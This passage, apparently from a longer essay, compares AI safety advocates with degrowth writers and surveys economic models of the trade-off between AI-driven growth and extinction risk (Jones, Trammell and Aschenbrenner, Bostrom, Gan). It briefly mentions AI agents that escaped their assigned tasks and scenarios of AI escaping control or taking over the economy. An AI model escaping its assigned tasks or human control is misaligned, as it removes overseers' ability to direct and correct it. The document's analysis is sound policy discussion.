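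Supporters of a treaty can reply that very few factories make advanced chips, and that the largest data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors already monitor uranium without controlling other work in physics. Monitoring chips also doesn't mean banning them, so a hospital that registered its chips could keep using them. These answers are fairly convincing for the next few years, while frontier AI still needs enormous numbers of chips. They would be much less convincing if a small company could one day do the same work with a few.

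Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume work, going as slowly as they could without losing.

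## What degrowth thinkers say about AI

Most AI safety advocates want a richer future and argue about when and how to reach it, while degrowth writers want rich countries to permanently produce less. Until recently, few degrowth writers had explained what this would mean for AI. When O'Neill and colleagues looked for earlier academic work connecting post-growth with AI, they named only two studies. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Pueyo asked what superintelligence would do in an economy left entirely to markets. In 2024, Marion Meyers assessed a type of machine learning against the ideal of convivial technology.

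This gap counts against the view that warnings about AI grew out of degrowth. In Pueyo's case the influence ran the other way, since he took the idea of superintelligence from AI safety writers and cited Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

### Pueyo on a market that no longer needs people

Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, begins by assuming that engineers can give a superintelligence exactly the goals they want, which is the problem AI safety researchers find hardest. In his scenario, companies use these systems to run themselves, and governments don't interfere. Pueyo thinks the result could still be terrible, because competition would decide which goals survived, whatever the programmers wanted.

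His argument starts from what companies do with their money:

RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

RE is retained earnings, the money that firms keep to reinvest. F is the value of what they produce, w is the wage and L is the amount of labour. K is capital such as machines, i is what owners receive on each unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. g is taxes minus subsidies. Pueyo argues that firms with higher retained earnings grow faster, so over time the economy fills up with firms that pay everyone else as little as possible.

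Suppose two firms each have capital worth 250, and each has 25 left every year after wages, wear and taxes. One pays 15 to its owners and reinvests 10, so it grows by 4 per cent a year. The other reinvests all 25 and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the second firm is about three times as large as the first.

Pueyo thinks that even the owners of capital would lose their income, because firms that paid them nothing would outgrow the rest. People who expect AI to replace workers usually assume instead that owners will become very rich. Pueyo also thinks that senior managers would lose their jobs to better decision-makers. Ordinary workers might keep theirs for a while, since human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, whereas computers need scarce metals. But firms would use advertising and emotional manipulation to make people work as much as possible for as little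 as possible. In the end, firms would sell mainly to other firms, and production would keep growing without benefiting any human.

Bostrom suggested in 2014 that if output became astronomically large, even a tiny share of it would make a person rich. Pueyo answers that this depends on which kinds of output grow. If online services expanded enormously while land still limited the supply of food, food prices would rise, and someone with a tiny share of total income might not be able to afford food.

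The argument is least convincing about owners. Shareholders can make a fortune without dividends by selling shares in a growing company, as Berkshire Hathaway's have done for decades. Pueyo suggests that firms might end up without human owners by becoming non-profits or by owning one another, but governments could forbid that. He concedes that his scenario is extreme but still thinks milder versions would be unstable, because people who profited from firms they couldn't understand or control would be like parasites on a more capable host.

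Pueyo and Verdon describe the economy similarly, as driven by selection among firms. Verdon trusts that selection, but Pueyo fears it because it rewards growth whether or not people benefit. Some AI safety researchers with no interest in degrowth have reached conclusions similar to Pueyo's. In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and states serve people partly because they depend on human work, and might stop serving them if AI did the work instead.

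Pueyo wants customers and public bodies to favour firms that pay good wages and use few resources, so that competition rewards those firms. One tool would be a "common good balance sheet", which would score each firm's social and environmental conduct and could include how dangerous its software is. He doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence, but he expects technology to change more slowly once firms are under less pressure to innovate. He admits that people would still find it hard to decide how far to develop AI.

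He also hopes that rich people might support degrowth out of self-interest, since they can protect themselves from most environmental damage but not from machines that take over their role in the economy. That seems optimistic, because a billionaire who accepted the whole argument could ask for a much narrower remedy, such as a law requiring every company to have human owners.

### Is alignment an economic problem?

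O'Neill and colleagues call their version of this worry the "economic alignment problem". They argue that people can hardly expect AI to serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it doesn't. Companies compete for profit and market share, which gives them reasons to rush and neglect safety. Many AI safety advocates would agree, and Amodei's proposals for slowing down respond to much the same pressure.

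O'Neill and colleagues also make the stronger claim that developing human-level AI in a growth economy would mean "training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". This is doubtful, because developers train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks, not to increase GDP. A model may learn to favour growth from what people write, but it will also learn the arguments for degrowth.

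Abandoning growth wouldn't end the race either. The Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without private companies or shareholders because it feared the United States, and a post-growth country could fear its rivals just as much. O'Neill and colleagues suggest developing AI in an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. That might reduce the rivalry, but countries could join one without giving up growth.

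### Enough instead of as much as possible

O'Neill and colleagues' most original proposal is to replace optimising with *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs sufficiently without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They illustrate the danger of optimising with Bostrom's "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because its only goal is to make as many as possible. An AI that satisfices would instead look for any plan x that meets two sets of conditions:

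nᵢ(x) ≥ mᵢ for every human need i, and pⱼ(x) ≤ cⱼ for every planetary limit j

Here nᵢ is how well the plan meets a need such as food or education, and mᵢ is the minimum people require. pⱼ is the pressure on some part of the environment, such as the climate or fresh water, and cⱼ is the most pressure that part can take. These minimums and ceilings come from Doughnut economics. O'Neill and colleagues write that humanity now exceeds seven of nine planetary limits.

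Bostrom considered satisficing in 2014 and found it less safe than it sounds. An AI with the goal of making at least a million paperclips could still turn the Earth into a factory, since that plan also meets the target and makes the AI more certain of having met it. The Doughnut's ceilings would be an improvement because they would rule out such a plan. But the AI's designers would have to list everything people value, because the AI could sacrifice whatever they left out. They would also need to make protecting everything on the list one of the AI's goals, which is the original alignment problem.

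AI safety researchers have looked for alternatives to maximising too. In 2016 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the "quantilizer", an AI that ranks the actions an ordinary person might take and picks one at random from, say, the best tenth. It would do fairly well and rarely do anything bizarre. Taylor was trying to make AI safer and did not object to economic growth, so preferring "enough" to "as much as possible" doesn't show that somebody supports degrowth.

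### Caps, ownership and tools

O'Neill and colleagues also want limits on total resource use, because making AI more efficient may not reduce it. If a new chip halves the energy needed to answer a question, and people then ask three times as many questions, energy use rises by half. Economists call this a rebound effect. A cap on the energy that data centres may use, or a "compute budget" that limits how much computing they do, would prevent it. Governments could also use Pigouvian taxes, which charge companies for the harm they do to others, though a tax doesn't guarantee a particular level of resource use.

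An energy cap would do little to prevent superintelligence, even though a compute budget sounds like Yudkowsky and Soares's limit on advanced chips. O'Neill and colleagues' own data show the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubling about every 23 months. At that rate, a data centre with a fixed energy allowance could do about nine times as much computing after six years, even without better software. To work as a safety limit, the cap would have to keep falling, even if it was already strict enough for the climate.

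O'Neill and colleagues would go much further on ownership than most AI safety advocates. They want societies to govern AI as a global commons, through several overlapping authorities instead of one central power or the market. They suggest that the main AI laboratories could become collectively owned non-profits, or that governments could nationalise them.

OpenAI is a discouraging precedent. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing. O'Neill and colleagues could cite this as support, since pressure from the wider economy changed the organisation. But it also suggests that a laboratory's legal form will make little difference while its rivals keep spending.

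The two movements agree most about the kind of AI they want. O'Neill and colleagues prefer tools that people use for specific problems to agents that act on their own decisions. They take the idea of convivial tools from the social critic Ivan Illich, and the warning about agents from Yoshua Bengio, who has proposed a "scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise want narrow systems for medical research. But agents are often more useful than tools, and by the end of 2026 companies were selling them widely. A post-growth economist would answer that this is why the pressure to compete has to be reduced first.

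O'Neill and colleagues don't oppose AI itself. They even suggest that human-level AI might make it possible to plan an economy around people's needs, with citizens choosing among the plans by direct democracy. This contradicts the e/acc founders, who think no planner can match a market. It is also in tension with the warning about agents, because people who relied on a machine's plans for their food and housing might find it very hard to overrule the machine.

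These degrowth thinkers are more worried than most AI safety advocates about what would happen if AI worked well. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs that looked easiest to automate in 2013 tended to be less satisfying, but that this pattern weakens or even reverses with estimates from 2023. They would therefore use AI for dangerous and repetitive work, leave jobs such as teaching and care work to people, and have governments guarantee employment. They also fear that "radical abundance" would make people consume more without making them happier, and want communities to decide together how much is enough.

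### Do data centres matter?

Post-growth writers disagree about how much AI's energy and water use matters. In November 2026 Kirsten Stade presented the "Limits to AI Act", a proposal from the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, in an article that Resilience republished. Stade begins with AI agents that had escaped their assigned tasks and the risk of extinction, then turns to energy, water, air pollution and noise. She writes that the largest data centre of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and that the chip company Nvidia has announced plans for one 100 times larger.

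Michael Kwet, who wrote the 2024 book *Digital Degrowth*, thinks people worry far too much about such figures. In Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?*, he cites International Energy Agency forecasts that data centres will use 3 per cent of the world's energy by 2035. That figure is actually a share of electricity, so their share of all energy would be lower. Kwet calculates that AI would cause just under 1 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions even on the highest estimate. Data centres account for about 0.1 per cent of human freshwater consumption, and agriculture for 90 per cent.

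Stade and Kwet can both be right, since a data centre may overwhelm a local grid without making much difference globally. If Nvidia's planned data centre ran at full power all year, it would use about 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity, which is a huge amount for one site but a small part of the world total.

Kwet objects mainly to growth and inequality. Truthdig's *The Case for Digital Degrowth*, which includes an extract from his book, argues that the digital economy does most of its environmental damage by making the whole economy larger and concentrating wealth. He points out that the United States has 4 per cent of the world's people and 31 per cent of its wealth. He wants poor people to consume more for a time, and everyone above a fair and sustainable level to consume less. If people shared the world's annual output of a little over $100 trillion equally, he writes, a family of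 four would have about $80,000. Those figures give about $50,000, although his higher number may allow for lower prices in poor countries.

Kwet therefore criticizes Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's data-centre bill from the opposite side to the accelerationists. Mother Jones' *Bernie Sanders and AOC are pushing a moratorium on data center construction* (2026) explains that the bill would stop construction and upgrades of AI data centres that draw more than 20 megawatts. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws to protect the environment, electricity customers, workers and "the future of humanity". Kwet calls the moratorium a speed bump. He would abolish the big technology companies and transfer ownership of the digital economy to workers and communities.

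In *Artificial intelligence can boost economic growth in an unprecedented way*, an article that draws on Meyers's research, the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT) warns that today's investments could lock societies into infrastructure that damages the environment and depends on further growth. This worry is more specific than Kwet's and easier to test. Investors who have spent billions on a data centre need decades of revenue from it, so a government that waits ten years to set a cap will face much stronger opposition.

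Some supporters of degrowth sound more hostile to AI itself. In October 2026 the campaign account DegrowthUK (2026) shared "The case for AI degrowth", an article by Matthias Schmelzer and Steffen Lange in the journal Nature Human Behaviour, with the tags "degrowth" and "No_AI". The "No_AI" tag goes further than Pueyo, Kwet or O'Neill and colleagues, none of whom asks for a world without AI.

### What each side would limit

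Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence is the closest that AI safety comes to a permanent limit in American politics. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said. Sanders also accepts that AI is valuable in science and health care, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

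| Proposal | Reason for limits | What it would limit | For how long | Future hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pueyo | Competition would leave people exploited or replaced | The pressure on firms to grow | Permanently | A smaller economy based on sharing |
| O'Neill and colleagues | A growth economy makes AI more dangerous | Resource use, private control of AI, autonomous agents | Permanently | Enough for everyone within planetary limits |
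| Kwet's digital degrowth | Inequality and overuse of resources | Big technology companies and high consumption | Permanently | Global equality and shared ownership |
| Amodei's proposed law | Safety work is falling behind | Use of new models to build stronger ones | 60 to 90 days for each model, unless a regulator extends it | Powerful AI that cures most diseases |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Loss of human control and the power of a few companies | Superintelligence and the most advanced AI | Permanently for superintelligence, until rules exist for the rest | Useful AI under public control |
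| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Superintelligence would kill everyone | Advanced chips and research into stronger AI | Until people know how to build it safely | Superintelligence, built later |

Like the degrowth programmes, Sanders and Casar's bill sets a permanent limit, but only on one kind of machine. If superintelligence were proved perfectly safe, Amodei, Yudkowsky and Soares would have no reason to keep their limits, but the degrowth writers would keep theirs because they object to an economy that uses ever more resources.

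### Pausing AI and degrowth as parallel arguments

Degrowth and the movement to pause AI have different aims, but *Pausing AI vs degrowth in rich countries* argues that they reason in the same way. It says continued growth could cause an ecological collapse that wouldn't kill everybody but might permanently reduce what humanity can achieve, which would make it an existential risk. It criticizes effective altruists for dismissing this possibility without studying it, and calls them the "LeCuns of the degrowth debate", after Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who dismisses fears that AI will cause extinction. A search of the Effective Altruism Forum found 22 results for "degrowth" and 5,287 for "AI".

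One reply is that the two arguments have a similar form, but that we can't infer anything about their conclusions from this. That seems right. Both arguments rely on the claims that carrying on risks a permanent disaster, that technical fixes won't arrive in time, and that stopping is possible with acceptable losses. Someone can accept all three claims about AI and reject any of them about growth.

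The comparison is most useful for the claim about technical fixes. Supporters of "green growth" expect clean technology to separate growth from environmental damage, much as optimists about AI expect alignment research to separate capability from danger. There is some evidence for green growth. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have roughly halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by more than 70 per cent, though degrowth scholars reply that such cuts are much too slow and don't cover every kind of damage. Nobody has been able to test alignment on a superintelligence, so a person could reasonably trust clean technology to work and not trust alignment research to.

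The two proposals are also difficult in different ways. A pause on frontier AI has to bind a fairly small number of companies and chip factories, whereas degrowth would affect what over a billion people buy. But a single country could defeat a pause, as Hsu argued, while degrowth would still reduce some of the damage even if one rich country refused to shrink its economy.

The commenters soon moved from the comparison to a dispute about energy, which doesn't help anyone decide whether to pause AI. The post's writer doubted that wind and solar could support a modern economy, citing "energy return on investment" (EROI), the energy a source supplies divided by the energy used to obtain it. The share left for other uses is 1 − 1/EROI, so a source with a return of 20 leaves 95 per cent, a return of 5 leaves 80 per cent, and a return of 2 leaves half. Another commenter replied that solar power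 is well above the level where the share falls steeply.

The same critic calculated that an equal division of the world's income would give each person about $10,000 a year, below the American poverty line, and concluded that degrowth would leave everyone poor. Kwet starts from a similar division and concludes that rich people must have less. The calculation doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the critic expects total income to grow and Kwet thinks the planet can't support that. Others objected that degrowth isn't opposed to technology and its supporters would welcome better solar panels.

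The post's complaint about consistency is fair. An effective altruist who has studied degrowth and found the evidence weak can still support a pause. But someone who calls degrowth impossible without looking into it is in a poor position to object when others say the same about a pause.

### "Democratising Risk"

In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticized existential risk studies, their own field, for being too attached to technology. Their paper "Democratising Risk" argued that a "techno-utopian approach" dominated the field. This approach combines hopes of improving humans through technology with the view that people should create as much total wellbeing as possible over the very long term.

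Cremer and Kemp objected that these values affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom would count a future without advanced technology as one, but they pointed out that people who care most about virtue, freedom or equality needn't be appalled even by a future without industry. They wanted a wider range of people and values to shape the field. They also complained that its leading texts usually treat stopping a dangerous technology as impossible or undesirable, and so recommend differential technological development.

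Some readers took this as support for degrowth, although the paper doesn't discuss economic growth. One argued that nearly half of all children died in societies without industry, so anyone who finds such a future tolerable places very little value on progress. Another replied that Cremer and Kemp meant stopping particular technologies, and that a city that bans its police from using facial recognition hasn't rejected economic growth.

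The second reader describes Cremer and Kemp's recommendations more accurately. The first has found a problem with their example, because many people who value freedom and equality would also be horrified by those deaths. But saying that some moral views can accept a future without industry is different from asking for one. Since 2021, more AI safety advocates, including Yudkowsky and Soares, have come to support stopping a dangerous technology altogether.

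## Whether slowing AI means giving up economic growth

A critic can accept that AI safety advocates and degrowth writers want different futures but say the difference doesn't matter, because slowing AI would leave people poorer either way. Several economists who value growth have quantified this.

An economy without advanced AI would still grow. American income per person has risen by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Suppose advanced AI would raise that to 10 per cent, which is very optimistic. A one-year delay would then leave the economy about 8 per cent smaller at every later date than it would have been without the delay. A ten-year pause would leave it 55 per cent smaller, although people would still be about 22 per cent richer at the end of the pause than at the start. After 50 years of a permanent ban, people would be nearly three times as rich as today, compared with nearly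 150 times as rich with advanced AI.

None of these policies is degrowth, because output keeps rising under all of them. But the critic is right that they would give up some growth, and that a permanent ban could give up an enormous amount. Whether that loss is justified depends on how dangerous AI is.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones, who studies the causes of long-run growth, took up this question in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines a planner who decides how long to use an AI and wants the greatest expected wellbeing. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and carries a chance δ of killing everyone. The planner should stop when:

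v(c) = g / δ

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI brings an expected loss of life worth δ × v(c) and a gain in consumption of g, so the planner continues as long as the gain is larger. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000, so v starts at about 6. If growth (g) is 10 per cent a year and the risk (δ) is 1 per cent, the planner stops when v reaches 10. Jones describes his risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

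People value a year of life more as they get richer, because each extra dollar adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose by dying. How quickly this value, v, rises depends on how fast extra consumption loses value, which economists measure by curvature, γ. Jones gives results for curvatures of 1, 2 and 3. His formula also gives the result for 1.5, a mid-range estimate in the economics literature.

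| Curvature | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8.1 | 2.25 | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If c is consumption as a multiple of today's, v is 6 + ln c under logarithmic utility. In that case, v reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or about 67 per cent. With a curvature of 2, v is 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when c is 11/7, which takes four and a half years.

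The answers differ so much because they depend on how much wellbeing extra wealth adds. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. With a curvature of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. Wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so the planner would be risking everything to improve life by at most a sixth.

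Post-growth scholars hold a similar view of extra income, so degrowth and caution about AI can share a premise. But Jones takes his version from mainstream economics, and the planner in his model would never stop growth if it carried no risk.

The result is also very sensitive to the risk. At 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5, below the threshold of 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Poorer people should accept more risk, because additional consumption matters more to them. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept a risk of up to 4 per cent a year in return for 10 per cent growth, while an average American would accept only about 1.7 per cent.

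### Longer lives count for more than higher incomes

In a second model, Jones assumes that the economy grows at 2 per cent without AI and that the risk of extinction arises only once, when AI is adopted. With a utility curvature of 2, the planner accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent to get 10 per cent growth. If AI immediately made consumption infinite, that limit would rise only to 7.1 per cent.

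The limit rises further, to 29 per cent, if AI also halves the death rate and so doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because the gain is "in the same units" as the danger. The strongest reason to accept a large risk from AI is therefore that it might keep people alive, rather than that it might make them richer. This supports the accelerationist argument that delay leads to deaths, but it makes "degrowth" a poor description of what people would lose in a slowdown.

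Jones compares adopting AI immediately with never adopting it, but his formulas also apply to a delay. The table shows the smallest one-time extinction risk that would justify each policy, if the policy removed the risk completely. All three columns use Jones's assumptions about growth, mortality and how much to discount the future.

| Policy | Growth only, logarithmic utility | Growth only, curvature 2 | Growth and halved mortality, curvature 2 |
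|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Ten-year pause | 6.6% | 1.6% | 5.8% |
| Permanent ban | 36% | 4.9% | 29% |

To be justified, a delay that only reduces the risk needs to cut it by at most about the same number of percentage points. A cut of one percentage point would therefore justify a one-year delay in every column, but a total risk of 10 per cent would justify a permanent ban only in the middle column.

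Jones points out that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk, though he leaves this out of his models. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's simple model to include pauses for safety work and growth without AI. Houlden later found an error in the code, and the corrected results include cases in which the planner should pause.

In Jones's model, people who care a great deal about the distant future should accept less risk than others if AI brings only infinite wealth, because extinction would destroy a future they value highly. With a curvature of 2, lowering the discount rate to reflect this concern cuts the highest acceptable risk of extinction from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 per cent, because every future generation would live longer.

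This seems to contradict Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", which put safety far ahead of speed, but Jones assumes that the planner can't wait. If the only alternative is that people go on dying at today's rate forever, a large risk may be worth taking. A planner who could first make the AI safer would get the longer lives without taking a 91 per cent risk. Jones's result is therefore a strong argument against a permanent ban, but not against a delay.

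### What economists would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and eventually takes over the main decisions in the economy. They compare a future in which its goals match human interests with several in which it causes extinction, immediately or later. A planner who is realistically risk-averse and can't eliminate the danger may prefer not to build the AI at all. As in Jones's models, this conclusion can change if wellbeing keeps rising without limit as wealth grows. But even then, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the danger.

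*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spending 5 per cent of GDP every year could be justified, provided the money reduces the risk. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In most of the scenarios he models, at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is worth spending, even when he gives no weight to future generations.

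At ordinary growth rates, an economy recovers a loss of 1 per cent of GDP in about six months. People who want governments to spend that much on AI safety are proposing a form of insurance, and economists who favour growth often recommend buying insurance.

### Could faster growth be safer?

The best economic argument against slowing down is that there is no trade-off between growth and survival. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) suggest that calls to pause AI have arguably revived a sentiment from *The Limits to Growth*, that people should slow technological development to survive. They argue that slowing down is usually a mistake, even for someone who cares only about survival. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped fund their work, which is some evidence against the view that effective altruists want to hear only reasons for slowing down.

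They begin with a world in which the danger each year depends on the level of technology, A. The total danger over all time is:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Here δ(A) is the yearly risk at each level of technology, and Ȧ is the speed at which society moves through those levels. The chance of surviving is e^(−X). If a dangerous stage lasts 20 years with a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of dying in it is about 10 per cent. Passing through the same stage in 10 years cuts that chance to about 5 per cent.

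Stopping is the worst choice in this model. A society that stops permanently at a level with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a world returned to 1924, which might be safer than ours at first but would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

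Their second argument is that richer societies buy more safety. When people are poor, they accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the extra consumption. As they get richer, they need it less and have more to lose. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows, as pollution has often done, in a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In an illustrative simulation, humanity's chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent, and a sudden ten-year leap forward in technology raises it slightly, by about 0.7 percentage points.

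The argument depends on several assumptions. Extra consumption has to lose value fairly quickly (a curvature above 1), or people won't give up enough of it for safety. People also have to be able to lower the risk without becoming poorer than they already are. And government policy has to reflect reasonably well what people are willing to pay for safety.

The assumption that matters most for AI is that all technologies speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that it may be better to speed up vaccines and discourage tools for engineering pathogens, an approach Bostrom called differential technological development. They also give an example in which danger rises with technology but safety improves only with time. In that case, a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. Many AI safety advocates believe this roughly describes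 AI, because alignment research and treaties take time, and faster chips won't necessarily speed them up.

Whether faster progress reduces risk also depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes from living with a technology, moving on quickly helps. If it comes from each new invention, like the rounds in a game of Russian roulette, going through the same inventions faster doesn't change the total risk, and only stopping reduces it. An AI that might escape control when somebody first builds it fits the second case better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that good policy widens the range of cases in which acceleration still helps, but the overall effect remains ambiguous.

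The pro-growth newsletter post *AI acceleration* applies their argument to AI, claiming that if safe development takes ten steps, a society that finishes them in 5 years instead of 20 spends less time in danger. That is correct if the safety work at every step can go four times as fast. Otherwise, the society reaches the tenth step with much of that work unfinished.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result is less opposed to Jones's than it looks. Both rely on extra consumption losing value quickly, which makes Jones's planner cautious and makes a rich society pay for safety. A society that follows Trammell and Aschenbrenner's advice might therefore have to accept some limits on AI as part of paying for safety. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude more carefully that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below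 that rate there is no trade-off between growth and safety, but above it there can be one, and neither version establishes whether today's AI companies are above or below it.

### When to launch a superintelligence

Nick Bostrom's earlier work gave AI safety advocates their main argument for patience, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he argues for considerable haste. He counts only people who are already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since they will all otherwise die.

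He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise the average to 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching it would increase life expectancy if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 per cent.

These limits apply to a choice between now and never. When people can wait for safety research, Bostrom's formula implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to:

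(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the rate after success (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent. If research cuts it by 10 per cent a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19 per cent, after eight months. If research halves it every year, they should wait until it falls to about 3 per cent, which takes 2.6 years. Delays are longest when the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate rate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress makes the wait short.

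Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a dangerous system is built but before it is released, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards such a system and being ready to pause for months or a few years before releasing it. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a critic of the race to build AI, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist and finds that position "abhorrent". The description is only partly fair, because many accelerationists would oppose the pause.

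Readers who replied to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong objected mainly to its moral starting point. They argued that people alive today also care whether their children flourish and whether humanity continues, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the starting point "all-things-considered", but thought it worth knowing what follows from one reasonable view. He also argued that governments act more as if they care about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. Another reader asked why he hadn't given more weight to ordinary medical progress. Bostrom agrees that an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence would justify waiting longer.

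His numbers also depend on how much people discount future years of life. With no safety progress and no discounting, people should launch even at a risk of 95 per cent. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, they should never launch at a risk of 50 per cent, because the extra centuries of life count for much less.

### Short delays, long pauses and bans

Bostrom thinks the way a slowdown comes about matters as much as its length. A leading company can spend its head start on extra testing without any new authority, and its pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it might exempt the military or drive the work abroad. An international ban would prevent some of these exemptions and moves, but it could become permanent by accident, and enforcing it might lead towards the global tyranny that Thiel fears. Chips and methods also improve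 during any long pause, so AI might advance very suddenly when the pause ends.

The economic cost of a delay also depends on what companies do during it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger AI, and safety research. Its regulator wants to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe without delaying any milestone by more than a year, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the laboratory.

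Gan's laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much. It can then repeat the research it would have done, at the same pace, with an eighth of its computers instead of half. In the version that puts all the spare computers into safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. But they lose everything in the first two years, and any company would struggle to survive that without help. Another version, which assumes more productive safety research, starts with seven and a half months of safety work, and customers lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value.

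The 75 per cent is from an example by the AI Futures Project, not a measurement. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and Gan shows that if it is too unproductive, no rule can keep both promises. Even so, the model shows how a one-year delay could mean losing far less than a year's worth of AI, because the laboratory catches up on some of what it postponed.

### Rivals, winners and unknown risks

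Jones and Bostrom mostly imagine one decision-maker acting for everybody, but real companies and governments compete. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, and the risk rises. Beyond a certain number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching human-level AI has a negative expected value for them. So the fact that firms are racing is poor evidence that they think human-level AI is worth the risk.

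States face a similar problem. In *The Suicide Region*, David Tan notes that investors normally delay a decision when the outcome is very uncertain, but the United States and China are speeding up even though they acknowledge that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan's explanation is that they are in a race, and each fears the other will move first. This rivalry makes it less useful for one country to delay alone and more useful for countries to agree to delay together, so a planner acting for all countries can favour a slowdown that no country would choose alone.

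The simple models also assume that everyone's consumption rises equally. If the gains went mainly to people who own AI companies, a worker whose income didn't change would have no economic reason to accept the risk. Gains in lifespan might be shared more widely, but not if the treatments were expensive. According to Bostrom, the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from faster AI development, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. A slowdown could therefore make sense for a healthy 30-year-old in a rich country but not for a 75-year-old with cancer.

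The risk figures are the weakest part of all these calculations. Jones's conclusion can change completely between a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 2 per cent, and nobody can measure the risk that precisely. Bostrom responds to this problem by setting a rule for acting on evidence instead of choosing a launch date in advance. In his model, developers test the system repeatedly, launch early if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it keeps failing. The tests are reasonably good at identifying terrible systems, but they usually can't distinguish a 10 per cent risk of extinction from a 20 per cent one.

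## Who opposes AI development, and how far the movements overlap

Who supports a slowdown does not affect the calculations about growth and extinction, but people often judge political proposals by their supporters. Michael Lind (2026), a political writer, argued in the magazine UnHerd that the campaign against data centres is just the latest cause of an older coalition of "anti-growth environmentalists, anti-corporate progressives, small-is-beautiful populists, and preservationists". He thinks many of these people object to industrial development itself, and that they made much the same arguments against nuclear power, fracking and the Keystone XL oil pipeline.

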